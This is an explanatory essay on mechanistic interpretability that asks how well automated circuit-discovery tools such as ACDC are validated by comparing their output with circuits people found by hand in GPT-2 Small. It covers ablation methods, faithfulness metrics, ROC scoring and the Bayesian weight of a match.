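# Validating Automated Interpretability Tools Against Mechanisms Found Earlier by People

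## Circuits in language models and how people found them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained neural network carries out by studying the numbers that pass through it as it runs. In 2022 and 2023 they did this by hand for a few simple tasks in a few small language models. Each task took a lot of work, so researchers (in some cases the same people) began to write tools that automate parts of it. A convenient way to test a new tool is to run it on a task that people have already analysed and compare the results. The quality of this test depends on what those people found and how they found it.

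### A transformer as a graph

A language model takes a text and predicts what comes next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a description of that stack that much later work on circuits uses. In this account, every token position has a running total called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream itself does no processing.

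Two kinds of component write to the residual stream: attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much to read from each earlier token (its attention pattern) and copies information from those tokens into the current position. An MLP layer is a block of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream independently, so it makes sense to study them one by one. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model that most of this research uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads. Researchers name a head by its layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token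 in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

A *component* is any part of the model that researchers choose to treat as one unit, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. An *edge* is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. Because the stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of every component in all earlier layers, not just layer 8, so the number of edges grows quickly. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, with separate edges for each head's three inputs (the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies). A *circuit* is a set of components and edges that researchers hypothesise carries out one behaviour of the model, and the hypothesis may be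 wrong.

### Ablation, on one pair of prompts

To test whether a component matters, researchers replace its output with something else, an operation called *ablation*, and see whether the prediction changes. Only observing the component is a poor test, because an attention head can carry information that nothing later in the model uses.

Take a prompt that opens with "When John and Mary went to the store" and breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small continues with "John". The task is indirect object identification, or IOI, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, analysed by hand. The second prompt of the pair is the same sentence with three unrelated names: Alice and Bob go to the store, and Charlie gives the milk. The grammar is unchanged, but no name occurs twice, so there is no right answer. To test head 9.9, say, a researcher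 would

1. run the model on the Alice, Bob and Charlie prompt and save the output of head 9.9;
2. run the model on the John and Mary prompt, and on reaching head 9.9, throw its output away and insert the saved one;
3. let every later component compute as usual from the altered stream;
4. compare the prediction with that of the untouched model.

If the preference for "John" shrinks, the output of head 9.9 contributed to it. This procedure is called resampling ablation, or patching. The other two common kinds of ablation differ only at step 2, where zero ablation inserts zeros and mean ablation inserts the head's average output over many prompts.

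The choice of replacement value affects what information the model loses. Zeros remove everything, including any constant part of the output that later components rely on, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with them. They instead used averages over the three-name prompts, which keep what those prompts share (for instance, that a name belongs here) and remove what varies (which name). Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have been a mistake, because some name occurs twice in every one of them and the average would have kept that information. Resampling also removes only what differs between prompts, and has the added advantage of inserting a value the model actually produces on some input.

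Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next has to use zero ablation, because mean ablation takes this as given and isolates the choice between names. The kind of ablation is therefore part of the definition of the task, and so is the second prompt used in patching. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with the person but misses any that detect that the answer must be a country.

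Heimersheim and Nanda also warn about redundancy. If two heads can each do a job alone, ablating either one changes nothing, so both look useless. The remedy is to patch in the other direction, inserting saved outputs from the John and Mary run into the three-name run to see which ones restore the answer. But this can miss heads that only work together, because restoring one of them achieves nothing. Roughly, the first direction tests whether a component is necessary and the second tests whether it is sufficient.

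A researcher can also ablate a single edge by sending the replacement to one later component while all the others receive the original output. To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it at once.

### How to measure the effect

The simplest measure for a task with two candidate answers is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right answer (here "John") minus the logit of the wrong one ("Mary"). Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, so a logit difference of d makes the right name e^d times as likely as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35.

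Logit difference ignores every token except the two names. An ablated model could keep "John" well ahead of "Mary" and yet rate "the" above both. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) catches this, because it compares the full distributions. If P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and Q(t) the probability after ablation, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) ),

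with the sum running over all tokens in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

*Faithfulness* is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's output when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Any measure of output can serve. For IOI the standard one is the logit difference recovered, which Miller and colleagues write as a percentage. With M for the full model's logits and C for those of the circuit alone,

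logit difference recovered = 100 × ( C(John) − C(Mary) ) / ( M(John) − M(Mary) ).

Suppose the full model gives the right answer, "John", a logit of 15 and "Mary" a logit of 11, a difference of 4. If the circuit alone gives 13 and 11, a difference of 2, it recovers 50% of the model's difference. A circuit that gave 16 and 11 would recover 125%, which is also a mismatch because its difference is larger than the model's. A negative value means that the circuit gives "Mary" the higher logit.

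Another convention, used in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), gives different numbers. It first subtracts a baseline, the logit difference on the corrupted prompt, from both the numerator and the denominator. If the corrupted prompt has John as the giver, so that the model prefers "Mary" by the same margin, the baseline is −4 and the circuit in the example scores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75%.

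### The IOI circuit

A model can solve IOI by finding the names in the sentence, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates. The answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and the names, places and objects vary in a controlled way. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives those same reasons for still using the task as a test case.

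Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced each head's output in turn with its value from a three-name prompt, but only on the direct path to the logits, a technique they named path patching. A few heads in the last layers had the largest effects. Replacing the output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 cut the logit difference sharply, while replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads mostly attended to the indirect object, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, the team computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. For these three heads, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

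The researchers next looked for what determines which name these heads attend to. They applied the same technique to the heads' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching those four made the copying heads attend more to the giver's name, so the four normally steer attention away from that repeated name. The four heads output information about where the giver's name first occurs but don't attend to that position, so they had to get the information from earlier heads. Two more rounds of tracing led to heads in layers 0 to 6.

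When the team ablated all three copying heads at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over. They kept the eight of these other heads with the largest effect, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Attend from the last position to "John" and copy the name into the prediction |
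| Negative name mover | 2 | Do the same with the opposite sign, lowering the logit of "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "Mary", the subject |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "Mary", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal by way of the token after the first "Mary" |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy "Mary" onto the token after it, for the induction heads to find |
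| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers fail |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. This is a strong result for such a small part of the model. The circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads (18%), but it uses each one only at particular token positions, so it includes just 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

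The figure also covers only attention heads, because the team left the MLP layers working normally when testing the circuit. Those layers matter too, since in an early trial, knocking out all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. A high score shows that a circuit is nearly enough for the task, but not that it contains every part the model uses. The backup heads illustrate this, and the team found further gaps with stricter tests.

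Patching one head at a time would not have been enough to find the whole circuit. When Zhang and Nanda tried it on the same task, every head they flagged belonged to the published circuit, but with logit difference as the measure they found only one of the three name movers. They conclude that finding the full circuit required both path patching and extensive inspection by hand.

### Greater-Than and Docstring

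Two other circuits regularly appear alongside IOI. For one of them, described in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model tends to complete with a number above 32. Their circuit has seven attention heads that pass on the starting year and four late MLP layers that raise the probability of later years. When only the circuit received the original sentences and the rest of the model ran on sentences whose starting year ended in 01, the probability of valid years exceeded that of invalid ones by 72.7 percentage points, compared with 81.7 for the whole model.

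The Docstring circuit is in a much smaller model, with four layers and no MLP layers. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied how the model completes the documentation of a Python function. For example, if the function takes the arguments load, size and files, and the documentation has covered load and size, the next name should be files. They tested a set of eight heads, which picked the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% by chance.

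### Two jobs for a tool

Conmy and colleagues reviewed studies like these and found a common workflow. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts, and a measure. They decide how finely to divide the model, then patch repeatedly until they have removed as many unneeded components and edges as they can. Producing the resulting list of parts is called *locating* a circuit. Conmy and colleagues built a tool, ACDC, that automates the patching.

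Explaining what the parts of a circuit do is a separate task from finding them. Wang and colleagues used patching to show that four S-inhibition heads matter, but this didn't show what information those heads pass on. To find out, they gave the model six versions of the heads' output, in which the repeated name was right, inverted or random, and its position was right or inverted. The logit difference was approximately 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where right counts as 1, inverted as −1 and random as 0. The position of the repeated name therefore matters more than which name it is, which a list of heads and edges would not show. Researchers have also started to use language models to explain what the parts do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 assigns a role to each main group of heads in the IOI circuit.

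A tool may locate components well but explain them badly, or the reverse. A program can check a list of components against the published list, but a person or an automated judge has to decide whether an explanation in words means the same as the published one. People build these tools for models and behaviours that nobody has analysed, where they will have no published results for comparison, so they first test them on IOI in GPT-2 Small, where people have already found a circuit. What does it show about a tool if its output contains the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and most of the rest of that circuit?

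## How a tool is scored against a published circuit

To measure how much of the IOI circuit a tool has found, researchers must first list the circuit's parts and agree on how to count hits and misses. Conmy and colleagues did this to test ACDC, using circuits that other people had published, called *reference circuits*. They coded each one as an *answer key*, a list of the edges that belong to it. Most later studies copy or adapt this procedure. *Recovery* is how closely a tool's output matches the key.

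### The ACDC algorithm

ACDC (short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery) starts from the whole model and deletes edges until only the important ones remain. The user supplies prompts that elicit the behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ, which is a small positive number. Let G be the full model and H the part of it that remains at any moment. When ACDC runs H on a prompt, it applies resampling ablation to every deleted edge. KL(G‖H) is the average KL divergence between the predictions of G and those of H. The algorithm then works as follows:

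1. Set H equal to G, and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component and list the edges that enter it, with those from the latest layers at the top.
3. For each edge on the list, run H without it and call this smaller circuit H′. If KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ, delete the edge permanently.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no components are left, and return H.

On the John and Mary prompt, deleting the edge from a name mover to the logits changes the prediction a lot, so ACDC keeps that edge. When ACDC later reaches the name mover, it tests the edges into that head, including those from the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues followed the same route by hand.

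The condition in step 3 compares H′ with the current H, so τ limits the damage from each deletion, not the total. With τ at 0.01, a hundred deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would all go through, raising it by 0.9 in total. ACDC also never restores an edge, so the order of testing can matter, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one experiment. For example, if either of two edges can do a job alone, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other.

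The size of the circuit ACDC returns depends on the threshold τ. On 50 IOI sentences with τ at 0.0575, it returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. With τ at 0.00398, it kept 443 edges. This larger circuit included the negative name movers, which the smaller one had missed, and some heads not in the published circuit.

### Counting hits and misses

Conmy and colleagues treat the search for a circuit as a yes/no classification of edges. Every edge in the model is either in the answer key or not, and the tool either reports it or doesn't. Two rates summarise the outcome:

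true positive rate = edges in the key that the tool reports / all edges in the key

false positive rate = edges outside the key that the tool reports / all edges outside the key

Each value of τ gives one true positive rate and one false positive rate. Lowering τ keeps more edges, which raises both. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many values of τ and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate to get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. An AUC of 1 means that at some τ the tool finds the whole published circuit with no false positives, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

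A tool produces only a limited number of circuits, and Conmy and colleagues chose to connect the resulting points on the curve with pessimistic steps. The curve stays at the lower true positive rate until it reaches the next measured point, then jumps up. This is cautious, but it greatly reduces the area under a tool's curve if its measured points are far apart.

### Turning a diagram into a list

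The published IOI circuit is a diagram of seven groups of heads, with arrows between groups but not between individual heads. To get edges between heads, Conmy and colleagues took each arrow and connected every head in the first group to every head in the second. For instance, the arrow from the four S-inhibition heads to the three name movers became 12 edges into the name movers' queries. They then added the connections between these heads and the MLP layers, as well as the model's input and output. The resulting reference circuit has 1041 edges.

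Only about 120 of the 1041 edges run from one group of heads to another. Most of the others involve MLP layers, which the test by Wang and colleagues did not cover. Most of the answer key therefore comes from a convention for filling in the diagram, not from experiments on the individual edges.

The Greater-Than key needed a more explicit compromise. In the published circuit, everything in the earlier layers feeds the queries of the attention heads in the middle of the model. Including all of these connections would have made them more than half of the key's edges. Conmy and colleagues included only those from the early MLP layers, which left 262 edges in the key. They also connected MLP layers within the same group to each other, but not attention heads within the same group.

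For Docstring, Heimersheim and Janiak tested their eight heads with all the connections between them. They also suggested which connections mattered most, but couldn't test this because they had no software that could ablate single edges. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the suggested circuit as an answer key of 37 edges, leaving out two of the eight heads because these play no role on the prompts in question. When they ablated everything outside the 37 edges, the average logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average the circuit in the key gives a wrong name a higher logit than the right one. A circuit of 98 edges that ACDC found by optimising logit difference scored 0.32. A tool that returned this better-performing circuit would be marked down for every edge that is not among the 37.

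### Why the same circuit has different keys

Later studies represent the same circuits with different sets of edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 963 edges for IOI, 235 for Greater-Than and 24 for Docstring, compared with 1041, 262 and 37 in ACDC's answer keys.

The size of the whole graph suggests why the counts differ. If the token input, the 144 heads and the 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 Small each send an edge to everything after them, with separate edges for each head's query, key and value, the graph has 31,320 edges into heads, 1014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits. The total is 32,491, the number *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives. ACDC's graph has 32,923 edges, which is 432 more, or exactly three for each of the 144 heads. The two IOI keys differ by 78 edges, exactly three for each of the circuit's 26 heads, and the difference for Greater-Than,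 27, is also a multiple of three.

The gap most likely arises because ACDC's graph also counts three links inside each head, from its query, key and value to its output, and Geng and colleagues leave these out. The two answer keys for Docstring differ by 13 links, which would fit an answer key that uses only some of each head's inputs. If this is right, the two sets of answer keys mostly describe the same circuits, and the gap comes from how the links are counted.

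Other choices have much larger effects. Geng and colleagues also work with small models that have a planted mechanism, one that researchers built in and so know in advance. One such mechanism has 30 edges if the key lists only the connections in its specification, and 587 if the key lists every outgoing connection of each component involved. Geng and colleagues needed the longer list to reproduce what the components do when they run normally.

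Researchers who score heads instead of edges avoid these problems but have to decide which heads count. For IOI, some keys have 18 of the full 26 heads, the number left when the eight backup name movers are removed. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library of thirteen circuit-finding tools, scores six of them against just 15 heads. A tool that finds the backup heads gets credit for them under the 26-head key and a penalty under the shorter ones. Recovery scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same tool on the same task.

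### What ACDC scored

In the best-known result from Conmy and colleagues, ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges for the Greater-Than task. All 68 were in the human circuit and they covered all five types of component that the human analysis had found, but they made up only 26% of the circuit's edges. Picking 68 edges at random would give no more than one from a circuit of this size on average, so the tool clearly responds to something that the human researchers had also found.

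The team used AUC scores to compare ACDC with two older methods, which they had adapted to the task. Subnetwork Probing learns by gradient descent which components to keep, with a penalty on the number kept. HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) uses gradients to score each component's importance and keeps the top ones. Both methods select components, so the team counted all edges between the selected components as their output. The scores below are for edges, with resampling ablation. In the rows marked "task metric", the tools optimised logit difference (or, for Greater-Than, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years) instead of KL divergence.

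| Task | Tool optimises | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

ACDC's ranking changes with the metric, even when the model, prompts and published circuit stay the same. It ranks first on all three tasks with KL divergence, but last on two of them with the task metric. On Greater-Than, switching from KL divergence to the task metric lowers its AUC from 0.853 to 0.461.

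This is partly because a circuit can't do better than zero on KL divergence, whereas logit difference has no such limit. An edge from a negative name mover lowers the logit difference, so deleting it looks like an improvement, and ACDC never found these heads when it optimised logit difference. A tool can also end up with a circuit that does the task much better than the full model. Some of the IOI circuits in these experiments reached a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

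The 68-edge run also used the task metric, the setting with the AUC of 0.461. These results can both be true because the curve moves between points in pessimistic steps. The 68 edges give a point with a true positive rate of 26% and no false positives, a strong start to the curve. But if the other circuits that ACDC returns in this setting give points that are poor or far from this one, the curve stays low for a long stretch and the area under it is small. An AUC below 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the tool picks edges worse than chance.

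The kind of ablation also matters. When Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, ACDC's AUC on IOI fell from 0.869 to 0.539, though zeros gave a perfect score on two models with planted mechanisms. They conclude that ACDC is not robust, and recommend KL divergence as the least flawed of the metrics they tried. The advice is reasonable, but they could see which settings worked because they already knew the mechanisms. Someone who runs ACDC on a behaviour that nobody has analysed can't check whether zeros do badly there, as on IOI, or work best, as on the models with planted mechanisms.

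### What an AUC hides

A user of such a tool mostly wants to know what fraction of the edges it reports are correct. This fraction is called *precision*, and a ROC curve doesn't show it.

A tool that finds 50% of the IOI key with a false positive rate of 5% is wrong about most of the edges it reports. The key has 1041 edges, so the tool finds about 521 of them. The graph has another 31,882 edges, and the tool wrongly reports 5% of those, or about 1594. That makes 2115 reported edges in total, of which only about a quarter are in the key. The false positive rate looks small because its denominator is the 31,882 edges outside the key. It would have to be about 1.6% for half of the reported edges to be right.

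The same two rates mean very different things for different keys:

| Key | Size of key | Everything else | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, edges | 1041 | 31,882 | 521 | 1594 | 25% |
| Greater-Than, edges | 262 | 32,661 | 131 | 1633 | 7% |
| Docstring, edges | 37 | 1340 | 19 | 67 | 22% |
| IOI, heads | 26 | 118 | 13 | 6 | 68% |

All four rows are the same point on a ROC curve. A precision of 25% on the IOI edges is still about eight times better than chance, since only 3.2% of all edges are in the key. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants a shortlist to examine by hand, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the output is the circuit.

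The AUC also gives most of its weight to circuits too large to be useful. At a false positive rate of 10%, a tool reports about 3200 edges that are not in the IOI key, three times as many as the key contains, and 90% of the plot's width lies to the right of that point. Conmy and colleagues noted that most of the points on their curves came from circuits that keep more than a tenth of the model's edges, which they didn't expect to be very important for circuit discovery.

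### How later studies use recovery

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for each edge it tests. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counted between 3401 and 19,940 runs for each of ten behaviours. In 2023 Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed a shortcut called edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge at once. Seth and colleagues give the score of an edge from component u to component v as

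score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u is the output of u on the normal prompt, x′_u is its output on the corrupted one, and L is the task metric. The derivative measures how strongly L responds to a small change in the input of v. An edge scores high if its source changes a lot between the two prompts and the metric is sensitive to that change. The method needs no separate run for each edge, but it treats the model as if it were linear. It also can't use KL divergence from the full model in this form, because that divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, and the derivative there is zero. The paper has the title *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and the standard of comparison was again the set of circuits that people had found by hand.

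Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced a tool called CD-T in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. CD-T splits an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then calculates how much of the deviation reaches each later part of the model. This takes seconds, where ACDC can take hours. CD-T reached an average AUC of 97% on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring when scored on attention heads. It does especially well on the negative and backup name movers, because its measure of relevance ignores whether a head helps or hurts the right answer. Hsu and colleagues call the human circuits an "imperfect reference standard", but their main evidence that CD-T outperforms ACDC and edge attribution patching is that it recovers those circuits better.

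CD-T did much worse in the comparison by Seth and colleagues. Their implementation recovered none of the 15 IOI heads, because most of the components it picked were MLP layers. Hsu and colleagues had allowed only attention heads as candidates, so CD-T could not pick MLP layers in their test. The implementations also differ, but the drop from near the top of the scale to zero shows how much a recovery score can depend on which components the tool may choose from.

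The practice continues in newer work. IBCircuit, which Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, presented at a machine learning conference, mixes random noise into the output of every component. For a component with output h, it passes on

λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is the noise and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the weights together so that the model's predictions change little while as much noise as possible gets in. Components that keep a high λ form the circuit. One attraction is that nobody has to design corrupted prompts to find it. To validate the tool, Bian and colleagues followed the ROC procedure from the ACDC paper at the level of heads, with circuits that contained 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the heads. IBCircuit came out ahead of ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and attribution patching on IOI, but behind ACDC on Greater-Than. Bian and colleagues suggest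 that Greater-Than may be harder for their tool to learn because it has many right answers.

*S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027; released in September 2026 ahead of the conference) trains a tool to choose components and sort them into two broad roles at the same time. Its graph contains attention heads and single MLP neurons. In the paper's comparison, IBCircuit failed to produce a connected circuit in GPT-2 for either of the two tasks tested. One of these was IOI, the task on which IBCircuit had done best in the original IBCircuit paper.

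Zheng and colleagues measure recovery as the percentage of the IOI circuit that each tool finds when it selects 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes. S3martCirc finds more than most of the other tools and about as much as ordinary activation patching. GPT-2 Small has more than 36,000 MLP neurons, so a tool is unlikely to find many of the known heads by luck. But this measure does not penalize *extra components*, which are parts that a tool reports but that are not in the published circuit. A tool that selects 200 nodes could score 100% with the 26 correct heads and 174 extra components. On a second task, in which GPT-2 completes a three-letter acronym, S3martCirc found four of the eight heads in the circuit that people had found, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a success.

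Khadka uses a similar measure for MechRL, a program that learns by trial and error how to prune edges and then applies what it learned to new behaviours. On six behaviours outside its training, it recovered most or all of the components named in earlier studies, such as all 7 for predicting a gendered pronoun and 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. The pronoun circuit had 628 edges and the agreement circuit had 480. The full model would score 100% on the same measure, but Khadka also ran checks that the full model could not pass so easily, such as a comparison with random circuits of the same size.

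Zheng and colleagues and Khadka both draw conclusions from recovery that go well beyond the tasks they scored. Zheng's group writes that their tool's match with the human IOI circuit "increases the credibility of its discovered circuits", particularly where no ground truth is available. Khadka reasons that because people found the known components without using MechRL's reward, recovering them indicates that MechRL's circuits capture the "actual mechanism" and do not just score well on that reward.

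## What agreement proves, and when it is circular

Zheng's group and Khadka both argue from a tool's match with a known circuit to the quality of its output elsewhere. The argument needs three premises:

1. The reference circuit is right, meaning that it is close to the *true mechanism*, the computation the model in fact uses for the behaviour.
2. An unreliable tool would probably not have matched it.
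3. The behaviours with known circuits resemble the ones on which people will use the tool.

If the reference circuit is wrong, a tool can score well by repeating the mistake, and a tool that finds the true mechanism loses points. The sections "Errors and gaps in the human analyses" and "Components that only the tool finds" examine whether the reference circuits are correct. But even with a perfect reference circuit, a match may prove little. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives evidence against the intuition that a tool must have found the correct circuit if its output overlaps heavily with a known one.

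### How much a match should raise confidence

Call a tool reliable if its circuits usually come close to the true mechanism, and suppose that before any test a new tool is as likely to be reliable as not. Bayes' rule says how a match should change those odds:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | reliable) / P(match | unreliable)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reliable tool matches 90% of the time, and we start out 50% confident that the tool is reliable. If unreliable tools match 10% of the time, the ratio is 9, so a match turns even odds into 9 to 1 and raises confidence to 90%. If unreliable tools match 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5 and confidence rises to 60%. The same match is weaker evidence in the second case because a bad tool could more easily have produced it.

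| How often unreliable tools match | Likelihood ratio of a match | Confidence after a match | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 13% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 53% | 33% |

As unreliable tools match the reference circuit more often, a match loses its value as evidence faster than a failure does. Suppose a tool has a 50% chance of being reliable, and reliable tools match 90% of the time while unreliable ones match 60% of the time. A match then raises the chance that the tool is reliable to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. As long as the reference circuit is right, recovery tests are therefore better at ruling out unreliable tools than at identifying reliable ones.

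Developers usually test a tool on more than one circuit. If the results on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring were independent, three matches with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to about 3.4, enough for 77% confidence. They are probably not independent, because whatever lets a bad tool match one of these circuits is likely to help it match the other two, and in the extreme case the second and third matches add no evidence.

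### Why chance is the wrong comparison

How often, then, do unreliable tools match? It is tempting to calculate this from chance. In the IOI run where ACDC returned nine heads, all nine were among the 26 in the published circuit. The probability that nine heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would do as well is

C(26, 9) / C(144, 9) ≈ 0.000000055,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. That is between five and six times in 100 million, so ACDC was not just lucky. But nobody proposes to choose heads at random. The realistic rival is a tool that picks up something real about the model, such as which components have a large effect on the output, without isolating the mechanism.

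HISP is a tool of roughly this kind. As Conmy and colleagues adapted it, the score of a component is the average over prompts of

| (c − c′) · ∂F/∂c |

where c is the component's output on the normal prompt, c′ is its output on the corrupted one, and F is the metric. HISP never tests how the components with the highest scores work together. It still reaches an AUC of 0.789 on the IOI edges, compared with 0.869 for ACDC and about 0.5 for random guessing. So this simple score gets nearly four-fifths of ACDC's lead over chance.

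There is also some evidence that HISP can find circuits that don't exist. Conmy and colleagues took a two-layer model that can do induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and shuffled parts of its weights so that it no longer could. They then used each tool to look for a circuit in the shuffled model that reproduced the original model's predictions. A good tool should fail at this. With zero ablation, HISP and Subnetwork Probing had some success, and the team concluded that both are more prone than ACDC to finding spurious circuits. On IOI with zero ablation, though, HISP was much better than ACDC at recovering the human circuit, with an AUC of 0.792 compared with 0.539.

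Beating chance is also easy because circuits for different tasks share many components. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small and, for each pair, divided the number of shared components by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. This overlap was at least 0.25 for every pair, and most were larger than chance would explain, by the same kind of calculation as above. Yet except within a few groups of closely related tasks, a circuit for one task usually had a faithfulness near zero on another. A tool could therefore return the circuit for the wrong task and still match the right one significantly better than a random draw would.

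The same team also found a circuit that largely matched the human one but did not work. It was the smallest IOI circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the heads in the human circuit. When they ablated everything outside it, its faithfulness was 0%, no better than running the whole model on the corrupted prompts. For Greater-Than, the equivalent circuit reached 51%. A circuit can have nearly all the right heads and still lack the connections that make them work. A measure of agreement that scores edges and penalises extra components would catch some of these cases, but many published comparisons score only heads.

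These examples can't establish a rate, but they show that an unreliable tool's chance of producing a match is far higher than five in 100 million. For measures that count only attention heads, 10% looks too low.

### How the answer key can shape the tool

A match is even weaker evidence when the mechanism people found earlier, or the work that found it, helped shape the tool. ACDC is a good case to study because Conmy and colleagues describe their choices in detail.

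ACDC uses the same method as the people who found the reference circuits, so it shares that method's weaknesses, such as trouble with redundant parts. In a test on a tiny transformer built with two attention heads, either of which is enough to produce the output, ACDC found only one. If ACDC and the reference circuit both leave out the same part, the omission doesn't lower ACDC's score.

The tool also starts from choices that people already made. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from one of the original templates, with the original three-name prompts as the corrupted versions. For Greater-Than, they used 100 sentences from the dataset of the human study, and for Docstring, they took both sets of prompts from the notebook Heimersheim and Janiak published with their analysis. A good corrupted prompt removes exactly the information that the circuit handles, and finding one is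 a large part of the original discovery. Conmy and colleagues found that all the tools they tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. Someone studying a new behaviour has to choose them without knowing what the circuit does.

The published circuits influenced the design of the algorithm. The team compared other rules for deleting edges by how well they recovered the IOI circuit. One of these, which deletes an edge whenever the metric changes only slightly in either direction, did worse than KL divergence. The team also justified KL divergence partly by "how empirically it can recover several circuits" that researchers had found with other metrics. The IOI score is therefore not an independent test of the version the team chose.

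A match is weaker evidence of reliability when a developer tries several settings and reports only the best. Suppose a reliable tool has a 90% chance of matching in each setting, an unreliable one has a 10% chance, and the developer tries four settings. If the settings succeed or fail independently, the unreliable tool's chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.9, and confidence in the tool after a match falls from 90% to 74%. To their credit, Conmy and colleagues also published the results for their bad settings.

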